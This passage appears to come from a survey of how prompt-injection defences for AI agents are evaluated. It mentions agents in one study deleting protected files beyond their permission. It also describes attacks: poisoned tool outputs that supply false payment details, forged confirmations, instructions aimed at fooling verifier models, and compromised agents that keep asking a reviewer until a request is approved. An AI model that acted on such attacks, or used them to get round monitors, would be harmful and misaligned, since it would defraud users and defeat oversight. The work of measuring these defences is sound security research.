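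The tool's reply contains no instruction for a detector to flag or for a model trained on the instruction hierarchy to ignore. CaMeL correctly plans to look up the account number and pay that account, and it correctly records where the number came from. If the policy accepts numbers from that tool, the payment goes to the attacker. VIGIL's verifier would probably approve the payment too, because the employee asked to pay the caterer.

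If the developer labelled the tool's output as untrusted, a strict policy would block the false payment, but it would also block every honest payment that relies on the tool. The label would correctly show where the number came from, but not whether it is true, which is what the company needs to know.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured how agents respond to false data that contains no instructions. Their agents answered questions, such as which store had the highest revenue, about small tables. Software between the agent and its tools altered some results, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store. The original tables stayed intact, so an agent that checked them could find the right answer.

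On 118 tasks, a GPT model run in three frameworks answered 92% to 99% correctly when its tools returned unaltered results. Its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the results were altered. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on numerical tasks also fell, from 100% to 68% in one framework and from 97% to 85% in another.

Retrying helped when the software altered only the first result, because the second attempt could obtain unaltered data. When the software kept altering results, agents sometimes checked their answer, received more false data and accepted the wrong conclusion. The finance assistant's position is closer to this second case, because a repeated lookup would return the attacker's number again. The assistant is also worse off than those agents because it has no original table to consult.

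The remedies that work against other powers do little here. Pinning the description has no effect, because the description has not changed. A sandbox could stop the tool from reading the company's other files, but it would not stop the false number, which comes back in the tool's normal reply.

Limiting the data that the tool receives helps a little. If the assistant sends only the caterer's name, without the invoice, the operator cannot answer honestly for small payments and return the false number only for a large one. The operator also has a harder time telling a test from a real payment. But the operator can still return the false number for every query, or start doing so on a particular date.

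Checking a second source is the only one of these remedies that addresses whether the account number is correct. Before paying, a program could compare the lookup tool's answer with the account number on the company's last undisputed payment to the caterer, and hold the payment if they differ. The attacker would then have to put the same false number in both places. The program would also hold payments to suppliers that had genuinely changed banks, until an employee confirmed the new account with the supplier.

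The second source must also be independent of the first. A company list that copies its numbers from the lookup tool every night will contain the attacker's number by the next morning.

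## Measuring how often verifiers approve attacks

Many of the stronger defences depend on a verifier, such as the program that compares the lookup tool's answer with an earlier payment, or the employee who confirms a new account with the supplier. A verifier's false-accept rate is the share of attacks it approves, and its false-reject rate is the share of genuine actions it refuses.

### Error rates when attacks are rare

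The figures in this example are invented. The finance assistant proposes 10,000 actions in a year, and 10 of them are attacks. The verifier wrongly approves 5% of the attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of the genuine actions. On average, the year looks like this:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Genuine actions | 9,890.1 | 99.9 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 9,890.6 | 109.4 | 10,000 |

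An attack gets through about once every two years. The verifier also refuses about 100 genuine actions a year, so only about 9% of its refusals are real attacks. In general, if π is the share of actions that are attacks, α the false-accept rate and β the false-reject rate, then:

P(attack | refused) = π(1 − α) / [π(1 − α) + (1 − π)β]

This probability, called precision, depends heavily on π. If half of all actions were attacks, the same verifier's precision would be 99%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the verifier's precision at a company that is rarely attacked.

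Low precision can also lead staff to let through attacks that the verifier caught. Whoever handles the refusals sees more than ten mistaken refusals for every attack and may start to override them without checking. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a verifier that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for this one.

False accepts are harder to find than false rejects. A supplier who doesn't get paid will complain, but an approved attack looks like the other 9,890 approvals. If one attack got through, an auditor who checked 100 approvals at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Companies therefore have to estimate the false-accept rate mostly from test attacks, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of attack.

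### Two verifiers that make the same mistakes

Suppose the company requires approval from two verifiers, each with a false-accept rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If they always fail on the same attacks, both approve 5%, and the second verifier has added nothing. For two verifiers with the same false-accept rate α, and a correlation ρ between their errors on attacks, the share that both approve is:

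α² + ρα(1 − α)

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the share from 0.25% to about 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%. A vendor who multiplies two error rates assumes the correlation is zero.

Independent errors also lead to more wrongful refusals. If each verifier refuses a different 1% of genuine actions, the company has to deal with nearly 200 wrongful refusals instead of 100.

Verifiers that rely on the same information are likely to make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model will probably accept the same forged invoice. A clerk who reads only a model's summary of the invoice repeats the summary's mistakes. A model that reads the invoice is better paired with a program that compares the account number with a record the sender cannot change.

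Attempts to save work can also make verifiers depend on each other. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who saw every highly dangerous action, plus less dangerous ones if a tracker reported that the agent had read untrusted content. To reduce the reviewer's workload, they then sent nearly all actions for review only if the tracker raised an alarm. With a perfect tracker, the rate at which a compromised agent carried out a severe action barely changed, from 1.7% of runs to 1.5%. With a tracker that never raised an alarm, the rate rose from 1.7% to 7.7%, so a test with a working tracker would have shown the reduced workload but not the added risk.

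### Models that read the attacker's text

A model used as a verifier often has to read text that the attacker wrote. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) try to limit how much of this text the verifier has to judge. Before each action, their software looks for passages in earlier tool outputs that may have caused it. If the agent has chosen an unexpected tool, the software hides one passage at a time and measures how much each affected the choice. If the tool was expected, the software looks for the passages that supplied details such as an address. The verifier then decides whether these passages contain an injection. If it decides they do, the software masks them and the agent chooses its action again.

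On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attacks, ActGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 51.1% to 2.1%, with GPT-4o mini as the agent and GPT-5 mini as the verifier. The verifier missed 2.6% of malicious passages, and one in eight of the passages it flagged was harmless.

With GPT-4o mini as the verifier instead, the miss rate was 1.5%, but 31% of the flagged passages were harmless. The agent completed 24.0% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 47.5% with GPT-5 mini and 35.4% with no defence. Someone comparing the two verifiers by miss rate alone would have chosen GPT-4o mini, even though the agent completed fewer tasks with it.

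A verifier's miss rate also leaves out anything the verifier never receives. When Wang and colleagues removed the search for passages that supplied an action's details, attack success on one part of the benchmark rose from 3.0% to 24.5%, although the verifier had not changed.

The researchers also attacked the verifier by adding an instruction for any safety auditor to judge the passage harmless. Attack success fell from 2.14% to 1.55% with GPT-5 mini, and stayed at 2.32% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.50% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They found no systematic deterioration.

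This result is encouraging, but the test used one fixed wording on one benchmark, and no such test is reported with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The instruction also asked openly for approval, which is suspicious. An attacker who could revise the wording, or gave the verifier a plausible false reason, might do better.

Some attacks would not need to deceive the verifier. One example of harmless text in its instructions is a passage that gives the payment details for a bill the user has asked to pay. This rule is reasonable, because genuine invoices contain account numbers. But a forged invoice from the caterer would probably pass too, because the verifier has no record of the caterer's real account.

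### Rules with a missing case

An attacker's arguments can't change a fixed rule, but the rule can still let an attack through if its author forgot a case. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran their strictest monitor, which grants permissions for each task, with a real model (Qwen2.5-7B), the monitor let through 7.7% of 156 attacks.

All the successful attacks were on one of the 13 tasks. The agent had permission to write a status report, and the injection made it report a false pressure reading. Each task had 12 attacks, so the 7.7% rate means that all 12 attacks on this task succeeded. An average rate describes a rule poorly, because a rule makes the same mistake every time and the false-accept rate is 100% for an attacker who finds the gap.

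The effects of missing rules also accumulate. In simulated runs of a compromised agent, the score for the worst action in each run, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 0.69 with the full policy and 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing.

### Forged and missing records

Some verifiers check a record instead of judging a message. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPMF, a verifier of this kind for agents with long-term memory. PPMF addresses a mistake models make when they summarise what an agent has read. For example, a web page recommends a workflow, the summary describes it as the user's own, and the agent follows it in a later task.

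PPMF stores the source of each memory in a field that the summarising model cannot write to. A program checks for a recorded confirmation from the user before any action with outside effects, such as a purchase or a password change. It ignores any claim in the memory's text that the user has confirmed the action.

With accurate records, no attack succeeded and every confirmed action went ahead. This result was close to guaranteed, because the genuine actions in the tests had a recorded confirmation and the attacks did not, which is exactly what PPMF checks. The tests with damaged records are more informative:

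| Change to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of outside sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to "read only" | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records caused only false rejects, because PPMF refuses a dangerous action if it cannot find a confirmation. Relabelling a source did no harm, because these actions need a confirmation whatever the source. But forged confirmations and lowered risk labels succeeded at rates close to the share of records altered, which suggests that nearly every useful forgery worked.

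An attacker who could forge confirmations would have no reason to stop at 10%. Xu and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover forged records, and they recommend logs that nobody can rewrite and confirmations tied to a specific user and action.

### Signed statements that are false

*SMSR* (2026) describes a defence that signs the entries in an agent's memory, which makes them harder to forge. It stopped every attack that planted unsigned entries, even when those entries were written to look like ordinary company policy. When the planted entries had valid signatures, 93% to 100% of attacks succeeded. A second component reduced the success rate to 37.8% for attacks with a single planted entry.

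*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can obtain valid signatures by taking over a plugin that already has permission to write to memory.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents that requires evidence for what a message claims as well as a signature. If one agent tells another that a test passed or that a person approved a refund, the message must include a record of that event. A separate service, the signer, keeps these records in a log that the agent cannot write to. The receiving software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts an agent's own report as proof.

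An agent chooses the identifiers for its own tool calls, so it could give one a name that suggests an approved refund when the call only read a file. A person's approval of that call would not show that they had approved a refund. PCM therefore checks what the person approved as well as the name the agent gave the call.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. PCM accepted 10 of those 712, or 1.4%. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 when used without extra checks. In all 10 messages that PCM wrongly accepted, the event had happened but was out of date. A set of tests had passed, then someone changed the code and the tests failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. A person's approval can go out of date in the same way.

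PCM also accepted 76 messages while marking the false claim as unproven. Ghosh does not count these as false accepts, which is fair if the receiver treats such claims as mere assertions. A receiver that ignored the marking would accept 86 false claims, or 12%. Both results depend on the signer, because a compromised one could produce false evidence.

### What a person sees before approving

A person can approve an attack because the screen describes a different action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a browser that an agent operates. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary confirmation dialog takes its description from the button, so the user sees a request to approve saving a draft.

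The approval card reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own interface, which the page cannot alter, and the approval covers only that recipient and amount. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, 72% with the ordinary dialog and 0% with the card.

All the users were simulated. With the ordinary dialog, the simulated user refused only if the dialog's description named an alarming action that the task had not mentioned. With the card, the user refused everything marked as high risk. The 0% therefore shows that the system detected every attack, but not that real people would have refused them. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the interface, not how often people notice an attack.

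The card also caused no false rejects, but the test tasks suited it. It marks a payment as high risk if the user's request did not mention the amount, and in the genuine payment tasks the user had mentioned it. An employee who asks the finance assistant to pay this week's invoices mentions no amounts, so the card would mark every payment as high risk. The employee would either refuse them all or learn to ignore the warning. Seeing the caterer's new account number would not help much unless the employee knew the old one.

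An attacker can also get a bad request approved by asking repeatedly. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised agent that keeps asking a reviewer for approval. The simulated reviewer initially misses 10% of bad requests, then misses more as requests accumulate. With no monitor in front of the reviewer, the agent got a severe action approved in every run. Even when the reviewer did not become less careful over time, the agent succeeded in 92.6% of runs, because each request gave the reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

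Limiting how many requests the agent could make per task lowered the rate, which was 17.3% with one request, 37.4% with two and 97.8% with eight. The strictest limit also reduced the share of genuine tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. With the task-specific monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action went through at any limit, because the monitor blocked those actions first. These percentages depend on invented assumptions about the reviewer, so they are better evidence for limiting requests than for any particular limit.

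### Judges that share the verifier's rule

To count false accepts, a test needs a judge that decides which attacks succeeded. If the judge uses the same rule as the verifier, it cannot find any false accepts. Suppose the verifier approves payments to any account on the company's supplier list, and an attacker has added an account to the list. A judge that checks the same list will record the theft as a legitimate payment. PPMF's tests with accurate records came close to having this problem, as did Deep and colleagues' test of an output filter, where the scoring program looked for much the same text as the filter.

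Aljumaily and colleagues used a separate program to judge each action by its effects, without input from any defence. Two of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 192 runs (96%), and the program matched their labels on all of those. One of them had written the program's rule, so the check was not completely independent, although the other labelled the runs without seeing the program's answers. The program tended to miss attempts that pursued the attacker's goal in different words, so the true attack rates may be somewhat higher than reported.

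### Scoring rules that leave attacks out

An independent judge can still use too narrow a rule. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, used three rules to score the same 14,294 trials of whether agents would delete files they were supposed to keep. The rule chosen before the experiment counted a deletion only if the call named the protected folder or something inside it, and gave an average rate of 1.21%. The rate rose to 12.9% when Leong also counted deletions of a folder that contained the protected one, and to 20.2% when every deletion counted.

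The 12.9% figure seems the best measure of harm, because deleting an outer folder also deletes everything inside it. Leong chose the rule behind it after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion because it lets a researcher pick the most flattering result. Choosing a rule in advance prevents that, but it doesn't make the rule correct.

Leong also corrected a score from an earlier version of the paper. A keyword search had counted GPT-4.1 mini as detecting a forged claim of authority in 98.7% of its responses. Two blind judges found that at most 1 response in 150 described the claim as fabricated. The search had mostly matched phrases in which the keyword was negated.

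A large number of trials can also make a result look stronger than it is. Leong tested an external monitor that allows deletions only within a stated area, and no file outside that area was lost in 1,350 trials. But 750 of those trials ended before the model did anything, and only 83 deletion attempts targeted files outside the area. The monitor blocked all 83, which is good evidence that this check works, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the deletions that the monitor allowed. When an intermediary with valid permission requested deletions inside the area, they went ahead in 31 of 42 trials.

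### Referrals and test data

Some verifiers can refer a decision to a person instead of approving or refusing it themselves. One is CASCADE, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) built and tested on 5,000 samples in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. Without its optional review by a language model, CASCADE's false-reject rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as refusals and 1.51% if only blocks did. The lower rate is misleading on its own, because CASCADE referred 68.5% of the samples to a person.

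The published counts also show that CASCADE blocked few attacks by itself. It blocked 23 harmless samples, or 1.51% of them, so there were about 1,520 harmless samples and 3,480 attacks. About 155 of its 3,425 referrals were harmless, so it referred about 3,270 attacks (94%) to the person and blocked at most about 6% by itself. If the person approved one in ten of the referred attacks, about 327 would get through, but a score that counts referrals as detections would still count them all as caught.

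The optional language model converted 1,492 referrals into blocks, which would save the person a lot of work, but it does not change the scores if referrals count as refusals.

The test samples also affected the results, because 65.6% of them were inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell whether a sample was an attack. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested the same texts with and without a wrapper, CASCADE missed 2% of wrapped attacks and 14% of unwrapped ones, and wrongly flagged 3.2% of wrapped harmless texts and 21.2% of unwrapped ones. The unwrapped figures are the better guide for customers, because real attackers will not add a wrapper that identifies their messages as attacks.

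## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

A real attacker whose message fails can write another one, but most published tests leave this out. They run a defence against a fixed set of attacks, usually written before the defence existed, and report the share that succeed. The result measures resistance to those attacks only. The developer may have trained the model on similar text or adjusted a filter until it caught them, while a real attacker can send something different. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security for this reason.

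An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or revises with knowledge of the defence. It does not have to break any of the defence's assumptions. An attacker who controls only the invoices that the finance assistant reads, exactly as the threat model says, can still keep rewriting them. But "adaptive" could mean one reworded email or weeks of automated search, so a result is hard to interpret unless the test states four things:

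- Knowledge of the defence. The attacker may know nothing about it, know how it works, or have the model's weights.
- Feedback. After each attempt, the attacker may learn only whether it worked, or may also see the agent's reasoning or a detector's score. Someone who sends the finance assistant a false invoice learns whether the money arrives, and probably little else.
- Query budget. This is the number of attempts the attacker gets. A small budget can miss failures that come late, as in Deep and colleagues' tests.
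- Success criterion. The share of attempts that succeed can be tiny even if a large share of targets fail at least once.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences. Each of their automated attackers worked in a loop, proposing text, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. The researchers allowed a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how efficiently. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

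| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell its source | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate the prompt from data | 100% |
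| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

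Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The contrast with adaptive attacks is clearest for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo with both adaptive attacks and the benchmark's own fixed attacks. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

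The rates are not a ranking of the defences, because the researchers generally followed each defence's original benchmark and chose the attack they expected to work best against it. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not prove that it is the best detector. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, so their results are weak evidence about injection. The attacker also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider would rarely see.

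The people in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which also favoured them. They beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that allowed a direct comparison, they succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison sets the combined efforts of a large group against one program, but it does show that a defence can survive an automated attack and still be weak.

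Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring instead of the defence. One raised its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

All twelve defences are designed to improve the model's behaviour or recognise an attack. None of them restricts the agent's permissions, so the results do not show that FIDES, CaMeL or Progent would fail in the same way.

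### A swarm of attacking agents

The models in those tests are now old, and many published attacks no longer work on newer ones. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Attacks from one of these competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether the problem was solved or the attacks were out of date.

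The experiments used 100 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record blood pressure readings instead. The attacker can write text only in the result of the agent's last tool call. The attackers' goals were deliberately harmless, so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous action. An attack succeeded only if the agent's next turn contained almost exactly the tool call the attacker wanted.

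The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. They shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far, but could not see the target's reasoning. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
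|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust target, but the swarm still broke 34 of its 100 scenarios when Argon was also the attacker. Argon would have had a perfect score if the test had used only Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. Small differences in the table mean little, since another table in the paper gives 17% instead of 11% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

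Feedback also helped attackers. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker and could read Argon's reasoning, Argon resisted 92% of scenarios, down from 100%. Letting the attacker learn from one scenario to the next had a larger effect. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no strategies to start from, Gemini resisted 35% of scenarios, but this fell to 5% when the swarm could save and reuse the strategies that worked. A criminal who attacks many companies that use the same model could also reuse strategies from one company to the next.

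The harmless goals make the results harder to apply to theft, because a model that records a blood pressure reading on a stranger's instruction might still refuse to send the stranger money. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine several harmless-looking steps into something harmful. In the main test, they also switched off the defences that normally protect the Gemini models. They left those defences on in a smaller test, which used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack succeeded in only 6 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 99 of 100 in the main test. The attacker, the goals and the budget all differed, so the extra defences may explain only part of this gap.

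### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were not independent.

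The likeliest reason is that some targets are harder to break than others. Suppose attacks work 47% of the time on a tenth of the targets and never on the rest. The average is still 4.7%, but the attacker will never break more than 10% of the targets, however many attempts they make. In general, if p varies between targets and E[p] is its average:

E[1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k

These attempts were not adaptive either. Anthropic's system card describes the benchmark as a pool of attacks that had already worked on several models. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, in coding tasks. But the system card gives quite different figures for Shade in coding. When the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), the figures were 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% within 200.

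An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts may be stronger. The swarm broke 13 of Argon's scenarios in the first 150 attempts. At the same rate it would have broken about 26 by attempt 320, but it broke 34. With only 100 scenarios, this could be partly chance, but the attack showed no sign of becoming less effective, so more attempts would probably have reduced the 66% left unbroken.

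Newer models do better on fixed attacks. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic says it retired the old benchmark because its models had come close to the maximum score. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they worked on several models. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
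|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

These attacks differ from the ones Opus 4.5 faced, so the figures do not show how much Claude has improved since then. Less detail is available for the latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the report, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operates a graphical interface.

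Shade's success rate against Opus 5 depends heavily on whether you count attempts or scenarios. In coding tasks with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. But Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of them. If the attempts had been independent, that would have happened in about 27 scenarios. With an added safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the number of scenarios with a successful attempt fell from 13 to 4.

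Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually cannot practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts may get them caught. This reasoning is fair for someone who emails false invoices to one company, but less convincing for a widely used product, since attackers can buy their own copy and practise on that. The test was also lenient towards Opus 5 in one respect, because Shade had developed its coding attacks against earlier models.

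### An adaptive attack on Progent

If software outside the model limits what an agent may do, an attacker has to do more than persuade the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested this with Progent, which blocks any tool call that the policy for the task does not allow. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every attack in the same suite.

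The adaptive attack targeted the policy-writing model, which can grant new permissions during the task. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack, attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
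| Office tasks, attacks that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average, attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average, user tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up well against the adaptive attack, which did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise weakened the attack, because text mild enough to look harmless to the policy writer may also have been less likely to make the agent act on it. The 2.6% could therefore be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence.

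The attack was only partly adaptive. The researchers knew how Progent worked, but they wrote a single template and did not revise it after failures. Nasr and colleagues' attackers made many attempts and learned from each one, so the two sets of results cannot be used to compare the kinds of defence fairly. Progent's designers also tried adaptive attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent test of adaptive attacks on defences that limit an agent's actions.

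The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the attacks failed even without it. In one case the agent read the injected instruction, ignored it and correctly listed the user's appointments. Without the office tasks, the average success rates would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Progent cut the share of Slack tasks that the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8%, and the protected runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Some attacks may have failed simply because the agent was getting less done. A stronger model might write better policies and fail fewer tasks, but it might also be better at carrying out an attack.

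The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools based on this kind of defence, so they have an interest in the result. But they describe it as preliminary and as one small data point.

### Two defences that both scored zero

Even a perfect score can depend on the model's behaviour. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared two pairs of simple defences:

- Gate and sandbox. The gate blocks a risky action unless the platform has recorded a confirmation for it. The sandbox restricts details such as the recipient to approved values.
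- Prompt and filter. The prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content. The filter blocks text containing words such as "transfer" or "delete".

Yin ran 12 versions of an attack in each of 30 scenarios, with a DeepSeek model as the agent. A third of the attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and none succeeded against either pair of defences. Attackers who rewrote their text after each failure did no better, even when they knew the system prompt and the filter's list of words.

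No attack succeeded against either defence, but for different reasons. With the gate and sandbox, the model proposed the attacker's action in 49.7% of cases and the software refused it. With the prompt and filter, the model still proposed the action in 23.3% of cases, but the action failed because the model usually left out details that the tool needed. The same omissions prevented the agent from completing any of the 20 ordinary tasks, whereas it completed all 20 with the gate and sandbox.

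The experiment also tested each part of the defence separately. Against the filter alone, the attacks succeeded in 20.0% of cases at first and 83.3% after seven rounds of rewriting. Against the sandbox alone, the rate rose from 6.7% to 30.0% and then stopped rising. No attack succeeded against the prompt alone or the gate alone. Yin expects a strong enough attack to overcome the prompt but not the gate, because the attacker cannot write to the platform's records. That is plausible, but no attack in the experiment was strong enough to confirm it.

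Both defences had stopped every attack in the earlier tests, but some attacks succeeded on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Out of 576 attacks, 4.3% succeeded with no defence, 1.9% against the prompt and filter, and 0.5% against the gate and sandbox. The gate and sandbox failed three times, always by letting the agent change the user's password. The rule checked whether the recipient was on an approved list, and a password change has no recipient. Yin treats these failures as outside the conditions of the guarantee, which is generous because the gate classes password changes as high-risk.

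The gate and sandbox also lost their practical advantage on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the agent completed 79.7% of tasks with them and 87.7% with the prompt and filter. On AgentDojo's three other suites, the gate and sandbox gave no clear improvement over no defence.

This is a small study by one researcher, who wrote the main scenarios and built all four defences. Most tests used a single model, although a second one gave the same pattern. As with PPMF, the test design partly guaranteed the gate's perfect score, because no attack could create a confirmation. The study still gives a good reason to ask why a defence let no attacks through. A company that relied on the prompt would have to test it again whenever it changed the model, while a company that relied on the gate would have to look for actions its rules had missed.

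### What zero successes can show

AgentDojo has 629 attack cases, and no attack succeeded against CaMeL when Ma and Schmid ran it on that benchmark. Suppose a defence stops 629 attacks out of 629, and the cases are independent. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^629. It is 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.48%

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 0.5%. If the true rate were any higher, 629 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound.

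At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 150 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. So even this result does not rule out a rate high enough to matter for the finance assistant, which reads invoices from outsiders every week.

The cases are not really independent either. AgentDojo creates its 629 cases by combining 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals. If success depended entirely on the goal, there would effectively be 27 trials, and the upper bound would be 10.5%. The right figure is probably somewhere between that and the bound for 629 independent trials, but readers can't work out where if a paper reports only "0 of 629".

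More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like those tested. Spotlighting let as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed, but an adaptive search reached a 95% success rate. The 1% figure was accurate for the fixed attacks, but its margin of error would have stayed far below 95%, and running more fixed attacks would only have narrowed that margin.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks, this time across 129 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a web browser. By the same calculation, an attacker might still be able to break as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. The attacks came from Anthropic's own adaptive evaluation, so the result is stronger evidence than no successes with old attacks, but it still depends on how good the evaluation's attacker was.

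An attack success rate of zero may not hold for the next model. When Claude Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking, none of Shade's attacks succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no added safeguards. Anthropic responded that it would develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In coding tasks, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts.

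Anthropic's later computer-use test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. If Opus 4.5 faced the same number, its score of zero was compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, still far below 78.6%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Either the attacker had improved or the newer model was easier to fool, and a company that upgraded from Opus 4.5 relying on the earlier score would have been exposed either way.

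## Incident reports and the boundaries developers set

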